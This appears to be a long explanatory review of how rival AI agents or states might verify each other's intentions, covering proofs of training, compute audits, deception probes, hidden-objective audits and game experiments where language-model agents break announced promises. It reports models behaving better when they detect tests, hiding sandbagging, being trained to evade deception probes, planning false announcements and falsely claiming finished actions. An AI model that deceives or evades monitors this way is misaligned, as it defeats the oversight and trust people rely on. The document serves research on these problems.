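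Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model, is closer to being provable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on how many added weights the training adjusts. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Anyone can then check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. But a proof that B used the data it declared doesn't show what the model learned from that data.

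Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how the finished model performs. The auditor says what it will measure, the trainer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the questions. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the score in zero knowledge. The proofs take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations of the network. If A audited B this way, B could not replace its model after seeing A's questions. But B would know in advance what kind of behaviour A meant to score, and could train the model to behave well on questions of that kind.

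All these proofs concern a model that B has chosen to show. To rule out undisclosed models, A has to account for B's computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into checking four claims: B produced its declared models and outputs the way it says, they pass the agreed tests, B's known data centres did no other work, and B has no hidden data centres. A cheat will fake whichever claim is easiest, so strong evidence for three of them gives little assurance if evidence for the fourth is weak.

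The report proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use and other signals. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. If each layer had a 40% chance of exposing a violation (an invented figure), the three that rely on people would together catch 78% of violations, and all six would catch 95%. These totals assume that the layers fail independently, which may not hold, because a state that can silence its whistleblowers can probably also coach the staff who are interviewed.

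The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. In particular, someone has to build prototypes of the traffic taps and sensors and attack them, and the rivals need small computing clusters that both trust, where they can rerun samples of each other's work.

Scher and Thiergart likewise think states could begin physical inspections at once, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Most of the other mechanisms they examined need years of development. One exception is a limit on the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer questions, which mostly send text. A group of 128 chips with fast connections inside and slow ones outside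 could therefore serve users but contribute little to a large training run. Another exception is a secure processor fitted to existing chips to check their work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

Such checks work better for large projects than small ones. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Suppose B declares 10,000 chips and A's power meters are accurate to 3%. B could hide the work of 300 chips, or 216,000 chip-hours a month. That is far too little to train a leading model, but it would let B run many copies of an existing one to look for flaws in A's network. The meters could therefore be accurate enough to verify a treaty on training runs, but they might not be accurate enough to verify a promise not to build an intrusion tool.

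Both reports also leave open whether the rules would serve their purpose. A could verify perfectly that B's model scores below some limit on a test of hacking skill and still not know whether that limit keeps A safe.

### Looking for the goal

A can use cryptography to verify exactly which model B has committed to, but not what that model's goals are. The simplest way to investigate its goals is to give it a chance to betray someone and see what it does. But models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such evaluations so immature that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if every problem with secure hardware is solved.

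If A has access to the other model's weights, it can examine that model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers, record the network's activity on each, and fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that separates the two. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests probes trained on simple cases on harder ones, in which a model with 70 billion weights concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

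That is impressive, but most alarms would still be false if deception were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive and the probe caught 95% of them, only about 9% of alarms would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues don't consider the probes good enough to be a robust defence.

Results also depend on the type of lie. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) assembled 72,863 honest and dishonest answers from four models in *Liars' Bench*. The three detection methods they tried consistently missed certain lies, especially those that a reader could not identify from the conversation alone. Agent A would most need help with these, since it cannot look up whether B's promise is true.

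A model can also learn to hide from a probe. In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues trained a model to evade probes for harmless concepts, such as a particular language, whenever the prompt named the concept being probed. When the prompt named deception, the model also evaded deception probes, though it had not been trained to evade them. The researchers taught this skill deliberately, and the model had to be told which concept was being probed. But a hostile B's owner could train it the same way, and an inspection treaty would probably specify what the inspectors planned to look for.

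A probe for lies would miss a hostile goal that B had no occasion to lie about. An audit looks for the goal itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim: to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in its training would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes, even when users would not want it. They also trained the model not to reveal this aim. Four teams who knew nothing of the aim then investigated, and three found it by searching the training data, provoking the model into odd behaviour, and using a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others had its weights and training data, which a rival would be very reluctant to hand over.

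Four attempts, three of them successful, are also too few to estimate a detection rate. The auditors examined only one model, so the exercise couldn't show how often they would find a sinister aim in an innocent model. A needs both rates to know how far to trust a clean result.

AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent investigate the same kind of planted objective. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second system pooled the findings of many separate investigations. Of these studies, this is the closest to A examining B, but the model under examination had no stake in the outcome and its makers were cooperating. None of the studies had an AI agent test a rival that had its own reason to resist.

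### What a passed test is worth

Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is peaceful. It needs to be 80% sure before it will hold back, which was the threshold when being caught unarmed was worth −3. A has a test that 90% of peaceful agents and 10% of hostile agents pass. If B passes, the chance that it is peaceful becomes

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54/0.58 = 0.93

and A can safely hold back. If B fails, the chance drops to 0.14.

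Now suppose hostile agents learn to pass half the time. Peaceful agents still pass the same test as often as before, but a pass now raises A's trust only to 0.54/0.74, or 0.73, so A arms.

| Share of hostile agents that pass | A's trust after B passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.82 |
| 34% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.60 |

The test stops being useful to A once slightly more than a third of hostile agents can pass it. Studies of planted objectives don't measure the actual share, because it depends on how hard real opponents try to pass.

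A could test B twice. If a hostile agent has an independent 50% chance of passing each test, two passes raise A's trust to 0.83, which is enough. But a hostile agent that has found a trick can probably use it to pass every time. If hostile agents that pass once always pass again, while each peaceful agent still has a 10% chance of failing by accident, a second pass lowers A's trust from 0.73 to 0.71. A would do better with a second test that the same trick cannot beat.

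Even with a flawless kernel, a proof that every peaceful agent passes and nobody can forge shows only that the model B has committed to is harmless. A hostile agent could still pass by keeping a second model on a machine A doesn't know about. If A initially puts the probability that B is peaceful at 0.6, and half of all hostile agents can pass this way, a pass raises that probability to only 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. A should then spend its next pound on finding hidden machines rather than on better proofs.

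### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, wants agents to be able to arrange such checks themselves. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes agents that would turn their users' wishes into a security policy, negotiate a joint policy with other agents, choose or design a protocol to enforce it, and report back with evidence of what happened. ARIA has set aside £49.8 million, and its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for open-source tools and basic research.

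In one proposed contract, verifiable forgetting, an agent proves that it has deleted what another agent showed it. This would make it safer for B to disclose its intrusion tool conditionally, as in the program games. The kernel could be a sealed machine that erases its memory, and the context would include the assumption that nobody had copied anything out first.

ARIA considers secure hardware practical now, though its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which is still too slow for many uses. It therefore suggests hardware for low-stakes uses and recommends cryptography for high-stakes ones where the computation is light or the parties can tolerate the delay. An arms agreement between A and B would clearly be high-stakes.

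ARIA's *Scaling Trust* centres on the Arena, a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will try to run these organisations successfully, while others will earn rewards for breaking their security. The Arena would therefore include an opponent that gains by defeating the check, which the audits of planted objectives lack. There are no results yet. ARIA planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027.

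The programme deliberately leaves the problem of agents' goals to others. ARIA believes it can make progress on coordination even with "misaligned" agents, those whose aims differ from their users'. This is sensible for many transactions, since a buyer doesn't need to know a seller's ultimate aims if payment and goods are exchanged at the same time. It works less well for A and B, because each needs to know what the other might do outside any protocol. ARIA also acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography could use it to collude against people.

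### Showing restraint before gaining overwhelming power

A clean test result also applies only to B as it is now. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have less reason to attack before it could do so. It is uncertain whether AI could ever give a state that much power, but rivals might act out of fear that it could.

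Patell and Guest identify two reasons why present evidence of a state's intentions may not predict its later behavior. One is that the payoffs change, so a penalty that deters a state today may be trivial once AI has made that state far richer and stronger. The other is that the state itself changes, as new leaders take office or existing ones discover what they could get away with. An AI agent would change in a similar way if it were updated or replaced by a successor model. Attestation could show that the software had changed, but not whether its aims had changed for the worse.

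They find that accepting a loss now cannot demonstrate restraint, for the same reason that burning money reassured nobody in the arming game. A deposit that others can seize works better. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that its hosts could seize or destroy them. But the deposit has to be worth more to the state than victory, and a powerful enough state might take it back by force.

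The strongest option is an act that makes the attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One version would be to build only AI systems that reliably refuse to help with the attack. A rival would need to verify that every system it knows about reliably refuses and that no other systems exist. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train them away. A system that refused to help with an attack might still invent something useful for one or help build a successor that didn't refuse. Forcing each generation to pass the refusal on to the next might prevent such successors, but it would make mistakes in the systems' goals harder to correct.

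Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and assets that would destroy themselves if their owner struck first. They consider these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. More feasibly, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, and give Congress more say over a first strike. Each of these would be weak evidence on its own.

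Weak evidence may be enough to reassure a rival that is unsure whether the danger is real. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The overall danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. If the rival would attack only at a danger above 5%, measures that reduce the 40% to 20% are enough to prevent war. Once the rival is certain that the United States will get the advantage, the same measures leave the danger at 20%, and reassurance would have to reduce the 40% to 5%. So a rival is easiest to reassure early, although the United States then has little power to show restraint with.

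## Experiments in which language-model agents announce what they will do

Most of today's AI agents are built on language models, and researchers can test directly how well these agents' promises predict their actions. They describe a game to the model, have it announce a move or assign it an announcement, and then compare the announcement with the move it makes in private. The announcements are what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and do not themselves change the payoffs. Because the games have exact payoffs, researchers can also work out who gains when an agent breaks its promise.

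### Announcements that the experimenters assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games, each played once with three to five players. Each model read the rules, the announcement the experimenters had assigned it, and the other players' announcements. It then chose an action in private and gave a brief reason. The other players existed only as announcements in the prompt. The model was told to maximise its payout and faced no penalty for acting against its announcement.

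In three of the games, players choose between two options. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone must give up a small gain or everyone suffers a large loss. In the Diner's Dilemma, people who split a bill equally choose between a cheap dish and an expensive one. In the El Farol game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go. In the other three games, players choose a number from 0 to 5: how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to put into a common pool, or how much effort to put into a joint project.

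On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68.2%. Group size made almost no difference.

The 56.6% rate compares with an expected 66.7% for a model that ignored its announcement completely. Such a model's choice would differ from the announcement half the time in games with two options and five-sixths of the time in games with six, which averages 66.7% over the six games. GPT-5-mini scored exactly that, with 50% in each two-option game and 83% in each of the others. The assigned announcements therefore influenced most models only slightly, perhaps because the models had not chosen these promises themselves.

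### Harmless and selfish deviations

An agent can break a promise without hurting anyone. In the effort game, called Weakest Link, each agent receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort. Suppose one agent has announced an effort of 5 and all the others have announced 3. If the others do as they said, its choices lead to these results:

| Effort it chooses | Its own payoff | Payoff of each other agent | Type of choice |
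|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 3 | Keeps its announcement |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Harmless |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Harmless |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Selfish |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | Selfish |
| 0 | 0 | −6 | Selfish |

Shi and colleagues call a deviation selfish if it raises the agent's own payoff but makes the group's result worse, and win-win if it raises the agent's payoff without harming the group. Cutting effort from 5 to 3 is win-win because the extra effort was wasted. Cutting it to 2 is selfish because the agent is still better off than if it had kept its word, but everyone else is worse off.

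In Public Goods, the token game, each player starts with 5 tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. In a group of five, a player gets back only 0.3 of each token it contributes, so it can gain only by giving less than it announced, which leaves the others with less.

GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83% of scenarios in each of two games, Weakest Link and Public Goods. All of these departures were harmless in Weakest Link and selfish in Public Goods, so counting broken promises alone would have shown no difference between the games. In Public Goods, Qwen3-30B never gave less than it had announced. Across all models and games, agents took a win-win deviation 72.9% of the time when one was available, and a selfish one 38.4% of the time.

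The classification assumes that the other players keep their promises, so a gamble can look like sabotage. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, an agent may be the only one to announce that it will volunteer, and then not volunteer in the hope that someone else will. Shi and colleagues count this as harming both the agent and the group, though they acknowledge that the agent may have been trying to free-ride.

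### Whether the models acknowledged the break

Another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasons agents gave for breaking 20,428 announcements and scored how far each reason acknowledged the break. In 54% of cases, the agent either didn't mention its announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that it was departing from it. For example, GPT-5-nano announced that it would catch one fish, took five, and explained only that the lake would survive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took five after announcing that it would catch none, and noted that nothing in the rules enforced announcements.

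Shi and colleagues write that most of the models broke promises without this kind of awareness, but their counts support this for only four of the nine. The share of unacknowledged breaks ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano, so the pooled figure does not show how much the models differed.

### When agents write their own announcements

Largely the same team then let agents make their own promises and play repeatedly. In each round of the experiments that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Agents Lie*, five agents went through four steps:

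1. Each agent wrote a private plan, covering what it would do and what it would say.
2. The agents made their announcements in turn, and each could see the earlier ones.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and its own plan, and chose its action in private.
4. The agents learned what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They could read their own ratings before planning the next round.

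The team used the same six games and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick. They tested 126 conditions, 18 with five copies of one model and 108 with a mixture of two. Each condition had 20 runs of ten rounds. The table shows how often agents in single-model groups acted differently from what they had announced.

| Game | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
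| Diner's Dilemma | 27% | 97% | 98% |
| El Farol | 37% | 49% | 99% |
| Shared lake | 54% | 74% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 62% | 29% | 66% |
| Public Goods | 20% | 26% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | 0% | 15% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. The share of announcements that agents broke ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude, from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT, and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama. This variation makes it harder for an agent to judge another by its record. Claude agents kept all 1,000 of their announcements in Weakest Link but broke most of their announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and an observer who saw only Weakest Link would have had no warning of the change.

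The incentives in the two games help explain the difference. Weakest Link is a stag hunt with more players and more levels of effort, so an agent that expects the others to give 5 does best by giving 5 itself. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that expects someone else to volunteer does better by not volunteering, even if it has promised to. A kept promise is weak evidence about B if B would have done the same without promising.

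Talk also did not lead every model to cooperate in the stag hunt. Claude agents announced high effort from the start, kept their word and earned the maximum of 5 each in every round. GPT agents averaged 0.6, which is what a group earns when everyone makes almost no effort. A single GPT agent among four Claude agents earned 3.79 when it announced first and 4.76 when it announced last, so its earnings depended heavily on which models it played with.

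### Planned or unnoticed?

The private plans let Shi and colleagues measure how often a broken announcement was premeditated:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that already differed from the private plan ÷ all broken announcements

If an agent has two options, plans one, announces the other and then breaks its announcement, it must have carried out its plan, so the break was premeditated. In the Diner's Dilemma, more than 99% of the announcements that GPT and Llama broke were premeditated. The share was above half in 13 of the 17 combinations of model and game in which agents broke any announcements. The clearest exception was GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, at 4.5%, where the agents mostly announced what they had planned and then chose differently after hearing the others.

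This result can be consistent with the earlier finding that models often break promises without mentioning it, because the two experiments required different things of the models. When the experimenters assigned the announcement, the model had no chance to plan a false one. It only had to give a brief reason for its action, and it could do so fully without mentioning an announcement it had not written. In the repeated games, each agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say. If the answers differed and the agent acted on its plan, the break counted as premeditated, whether or not the agent described it as breaking a promise. An agent could therefore count as planning its deviation by the second measure and as unaware of it by the first.

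Asking separately for a plan and an announcement may also have suggested to the agents that the two could differ. To test this, researchers would have to let the same models write their own announcements without first asking them for a plan.

The results give some idea of what agent A would gain if B let it read B's plans, although plans cannot reveal a decision that B has not yet made. GPT's plans would have exposed nearly every false announcement it made in the Diner's Dilemma, but fewer than one in twenty in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

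### Honesty about the wrong thing

Agents became more honest over repeated rounds in several games. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In Public Goods, the share of broken announcements fell over the ten rounds from 100% to 8% for Claude and from 97% to 5% for GPT. In Weakest Link, it fell from 57% to 11% for GPT and from 72% to 10% for Llama.

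However, the agents did not always become more cooperative as they became more honest. In Public Goods, each player gets 5 when nobody contributes and 7.5 when everyone contributes everything. GPT's average payoff fell from 5.12 in the first round to 5.03 in the last, so its agents had mostly learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute almost nothing. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means an average contribution of about two tokens out of five. If A and B learned honesty as the GPT agents did, each would truthfully announce that it was building an intrusion tool.

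The trust ratings have the same limitation. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma, all five agents ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they announced their real orders. Their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4, although their payoffs had not improved. The agents were rating how well announcements matched orders, which is only part of what A needs to know about B.

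Honesty clearly fell over time only for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Its agents broke 10% of their announcements in the first round, 38% in the sixth and 33% in the last. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to leave the volunteering to others, but their average payoff fell from −0.12 to −1.53 as groups more often ended up with no volunteer.

### Announcing the selfish act and then cooperating

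In the Diner's Dilemma, a five-player prisoner's dilemma, GPT and Llama broke their announcements about equally often but did opposite things. Each diner gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who alone orders the expensive dish gets 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each.

GPT agents promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and each got a payoff of 2. Llama agents did the opposite, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and got 2.99 on average. The Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements, always or nearly always in a way that helped the others. Shi and colleagues don't establish why, but the agents may have misunderstood how to play the game rather than acted out of anything like goodwill.

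Even so, the case shows that a broken promise need not signal hostility. Whether B meets A's trust threshold depends on the probability that B will hold back, given what B has said. That probability is high if B behaves like a Llama agent in this game and announces that it will arm, and low if B behaves like a GPT agent and promises restraint. A could learn either pattern from experience and predict both agents well, but only if its records showed which way each promise had been broken, because a simple count of broken promises would put the two agents in the same class.

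The Llama agents themselves didn't learn this. They saw one another cooperate in almost every round, yet gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5. The scale probably contributed to the low ratings, because its lowest score was for an agent that would "definitely defect/lie", which combines defecting and lying.

An agent that announces aggression and then holds back also creates a danger that the game's payoffs don't capture. A peaceful rival that believes the announcement would arm before learning the truth.

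### Groups that mix models

When the researchers mixed models, one side sometimes did much worse than the other, and the gap lasted from the first round to the tenth. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 on average, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made Llama's position worse in both groups.

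Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats them as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others promise to, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding and order the expensive one. If so, exchanging promises would leave the more trusting agent worse off.

The payoff gap is clearer than the reason for it. Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. If only Llama were following announcements, one would expect the reverse. The gap also depended on the mix of models in the group. In a group of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents.

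One agent can earn far more than the others without exploiting them. In the El Farol game, a Claude agent playing with four Llama agents earned 7.40 on average, while the Llama agents earned 0.04. But the Llama agents mostly stayed at home, and they also earned almost nothing when they played only among themselves. Claude earned more by taking a place at the bar that they had left empty.

Still, the pairings show that tests of a model against copies of itself don't reliably predict how it will interact with a different model. If A's owner had run only such tests, it could have concluded that announcements worked well, which would have been wrong once A was paired with B.

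### Promises that an agent cannot keep

An agent can make promises it cannot keep without intending to deceive. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" even though they will not run again until the user writes. The researchers call a promise empty if neither the agent's tools nor the system that runs the agent could carry it out.

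In one experiment, four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) received 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. With no tools available, the models failed in 45.9% of their responses: in 37.2% they promised something they could not do, and in 8.7% they falsely claimed to have already done something. Telling the models in a few plain sentences that they could not act after the conversation reduced the failure rate to 25.0%.

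An automated checker produced these figures, and human reviewers thought it labeled too many replies as empty. Allowing for this, Tang and colleagues estimated that the failure rate for models without tools was at least 31.5%. Even models with a tool for scheduling reminders sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool.

These were promises to users in a single exchange, but the same problem could affect two rival agents. Suppose B promises to warn A before it resumes work on its intrusion tool. If B keeps no memory between sessions and runs only when its owner starts it, A may never get the warning, even if B is peaceful. A can check for this problem without learning B's goal, because it needs to know only what tools B has, what B remembers and when B runs. If B passes the check, A still won't know whether B will keep its promise, only that it can.

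An agent with the right tools can also lose track of a promise or let the wrong person cancel it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed an assistant in a company chat, where it promised an employee to do something later, such as booking a room once an agenda was final. When nobody cancelled and the assistant had no instructions about cancellations, the six models failed to keep between 8% and 64% of these promises. Some failures occurred because one kind of request left out a text the assistant needed.

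Other people could also talk the assistant out of its promise. After a colleague with no authority over the promise cancelled it directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, acknowledged a cancellation by the person it had made the promise to, but still carried out the promise in 69% of runs. If several people can give B instructions, A needs to know which of them could make B abandon its promise.

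### How far the results carry over

All six games in the two studies of promise-breaking are standard textbook examples, and the El Farol prompt gives the bar's name. The models have probably seen analyses of these games in training, so a model that orders the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma may be repeating a textbook answer instead of weighing its promise against its payoff. This cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT and Llama played that game in opposite ways, though both presumably had access to the same textbooks. But the two studies use the same games and payoffs, so their agreement doesn't show that the results would hold in unfamiliar situations.

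The wording of the prompts may matter even more. In both studies, the agents were told to maximise their payout but were not told to keep their word, so an agent that broke a promise might simply have been following instructions. Neither study reports a version in which agents were asked to be honest, so they cannot show how much difference this would make.

In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped promises on the word of people who had no authority to cancel them in 28% of cases. Adding a single paragraph to its instructions that explained who could cancel a promise cut this to 1%. The result is encouraging for owners who want reliable agents, but less so for A, because B's owner writes B's instructions and can change them after A finishes testing. A would need attestation, or something like it, to cover the instructions as well as the model.

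The agents also had little at stake, since their goal came from a line in the prompt and the points they won had no use outside the game. When Shi and colleagues asked each question in the one-shot games five times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time in 93% of scenarios, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22%. It is hard to say that an agent intends something when its choice changes that easily. An agent with a lasting goal might keep its promises more carefully to protect its reputation, or it might save deception for when it mattered most.

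For these reasons, the percentages are not estimates of how often working agents would break promises, and Shi and colleagues warn against using them that way. The experiments better support the weaker conclusion that agents built on these models can announce one thing and do another when they are told to pursue a payoff. An announcement alone should therefore not reassure a rival, and neither should a good record from a game with different incentives. Clear counterexamples are enough to support both points, and the experiments provide many.

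The findings about planning and awareness are less secure because they rely on what the models wrote. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action. In a one-shot game, Qwen3-30B explained that it should keep its promise to catch no fish, but the recorded action was to catch five. Either the explanation did not describe the model's choice, or the researchers matched it with the wrong action. OpenAI also filters its models' reasoning before outsiders see it. These problems do not affect the rates of promise-breaking or the payoff gaps, which come from recorded announcements and actions.

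The repeated games partly check the one-shot results with newer models, but the same team ran them, so they are not an independent replication. GPT-6.1 Sol is more recent than any model in either study, and it did much better on promises to users. Tang and colleagues found that it failed in only 4.4% of responses when it had no tools. In most of the others, it openly declined the request or told the user how to get the same result another way, and it never claimed to have done something it hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. It had nothing to gain by breaking a promise in either of the experiments that included it, so they cannot show whether it would keep a promise when it would gain by breaking it.

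## Experiments in which agents disclose strategies or bind themselves by contract

An agent can announce one action and then take another. In another group of experiments, agents instead disclose the strategy that will act for them, or accept a contract that changes the payoff from each action.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, readers of the forum LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. They entered 21 programs, and each played every other program once. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all three ignored their opponent's code and acted at random. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) takes this as a sign that attempts to analyze opponents' code had failed badly.

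Much of the ranking was due to luck, however. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When one reader reran the tournament 100 times, these three averaged 26.1 each, and the random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh place. The new leader, with 37.1 points, cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else. The program in second place had defected in every match of the original tournament. So ignoring the opponent's code was not the best policy, but being able to read it hadn't produced much cooperation.

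The more ambitious programs ran their opponent's code to predict its move, and this failed in several ways. An opponent that acted at random could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match. One program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran simulations of its own. Another cooperated with a defector because the defector's code contained the word "quine". The program that led the rerun included a check for whether an opponent was simulating it, but no opponent triggered it.

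A commenter on the results pointed out that Rice's theorem implies no method can work out what every possible program will do. If A and B want to reassure each other, each can still write a simple program that is easy to analyse and refuse to trust one that isn't, but an adversary has an incentive to make its code confusing. The tournament is weak evidence of how hard such analysis would be for a serious effort, since several entrants said they had little time or barely knew the programming language.

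### Language models as readers of code

Language models read code much better than those programs did. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they also replaced all the other names with meaningless strings. Programs that used chance were harder to predict, as they had been in 2013.

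How much an accuracy of 88% helps A depends on how many of the programs it meets are cooperative. Suppose a model is equally accurate on cooperative and uncooperative programs. If half of all programs are cooperative, a program the model judges cooperative has an 88% chance of being so. If only a fifth are, the chance is 65%, which is too low for an agent that needs to be 80% sure before it disarms. The strategies also came from a public library and were written to play well, not to fool a reader, so the test doesn't show how accurately a model would judge code designed to mislead it.

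Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closer to that question by having agents write programs that played against each other. Two agents, both running the model Kimi-K2, each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. After seeing the results and each other's code, they wrote new programs, and they repeated this until each had written ten. Each program could also read the other's code during play. One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). In the other, the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains a point for a coin of its own colour and loses two if the other player takes a coin of that colour.

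The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The cooperative agents lost some of their payoff to the other two types, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. According to classifications by another model, GPT-4o, only the deceptive agents often wrote code mainly to mislead, while the cooperative agents concentrated on defending themselves. GPT-4o also classified fewer than 10% of the responses after the first round of writing as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

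Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which more successful types of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

It isn't clear how much of the cooperation depended on reading code. Ten rounds give a program time to reward and punish its opponent, which can sustain cooperation without disclosure. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple programs that copied the opponent's last move. In both games, the agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards.

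Reading a program also reveals little about the model that wrote it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have agents exchange code because one neural network cannot interpret another's weights. They tested the method on coordination games and a shared foraging task, which provide little evidence about trust between rivals. But rivals' models would be equally unable to interpret each other's weights. If B's model writes a new program every day, A can read today's program without knowing what tomorrow's will do.

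### Strategies written in plain language

Glass removed the code, reasoning that if an agent would ask a language model what its opponent's program does, the agents might as well exchange descriptions of their strategies. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. The dictator can read the recipient's strategy before the decision. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and determines what the dictator's strategy requires.

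An amount v is worth ln(1 + v) to a player, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Taking everything gives the dictator ln 61, or 4.11, and taking half gives ln 31, or 3.43. Sharing equally therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

Nine strategies played both roles against each other and against themselves. The table counts the decisions for five of them.

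| Strategy | Rule | Times it shared | Times others or its copy shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those that would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those that are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
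| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

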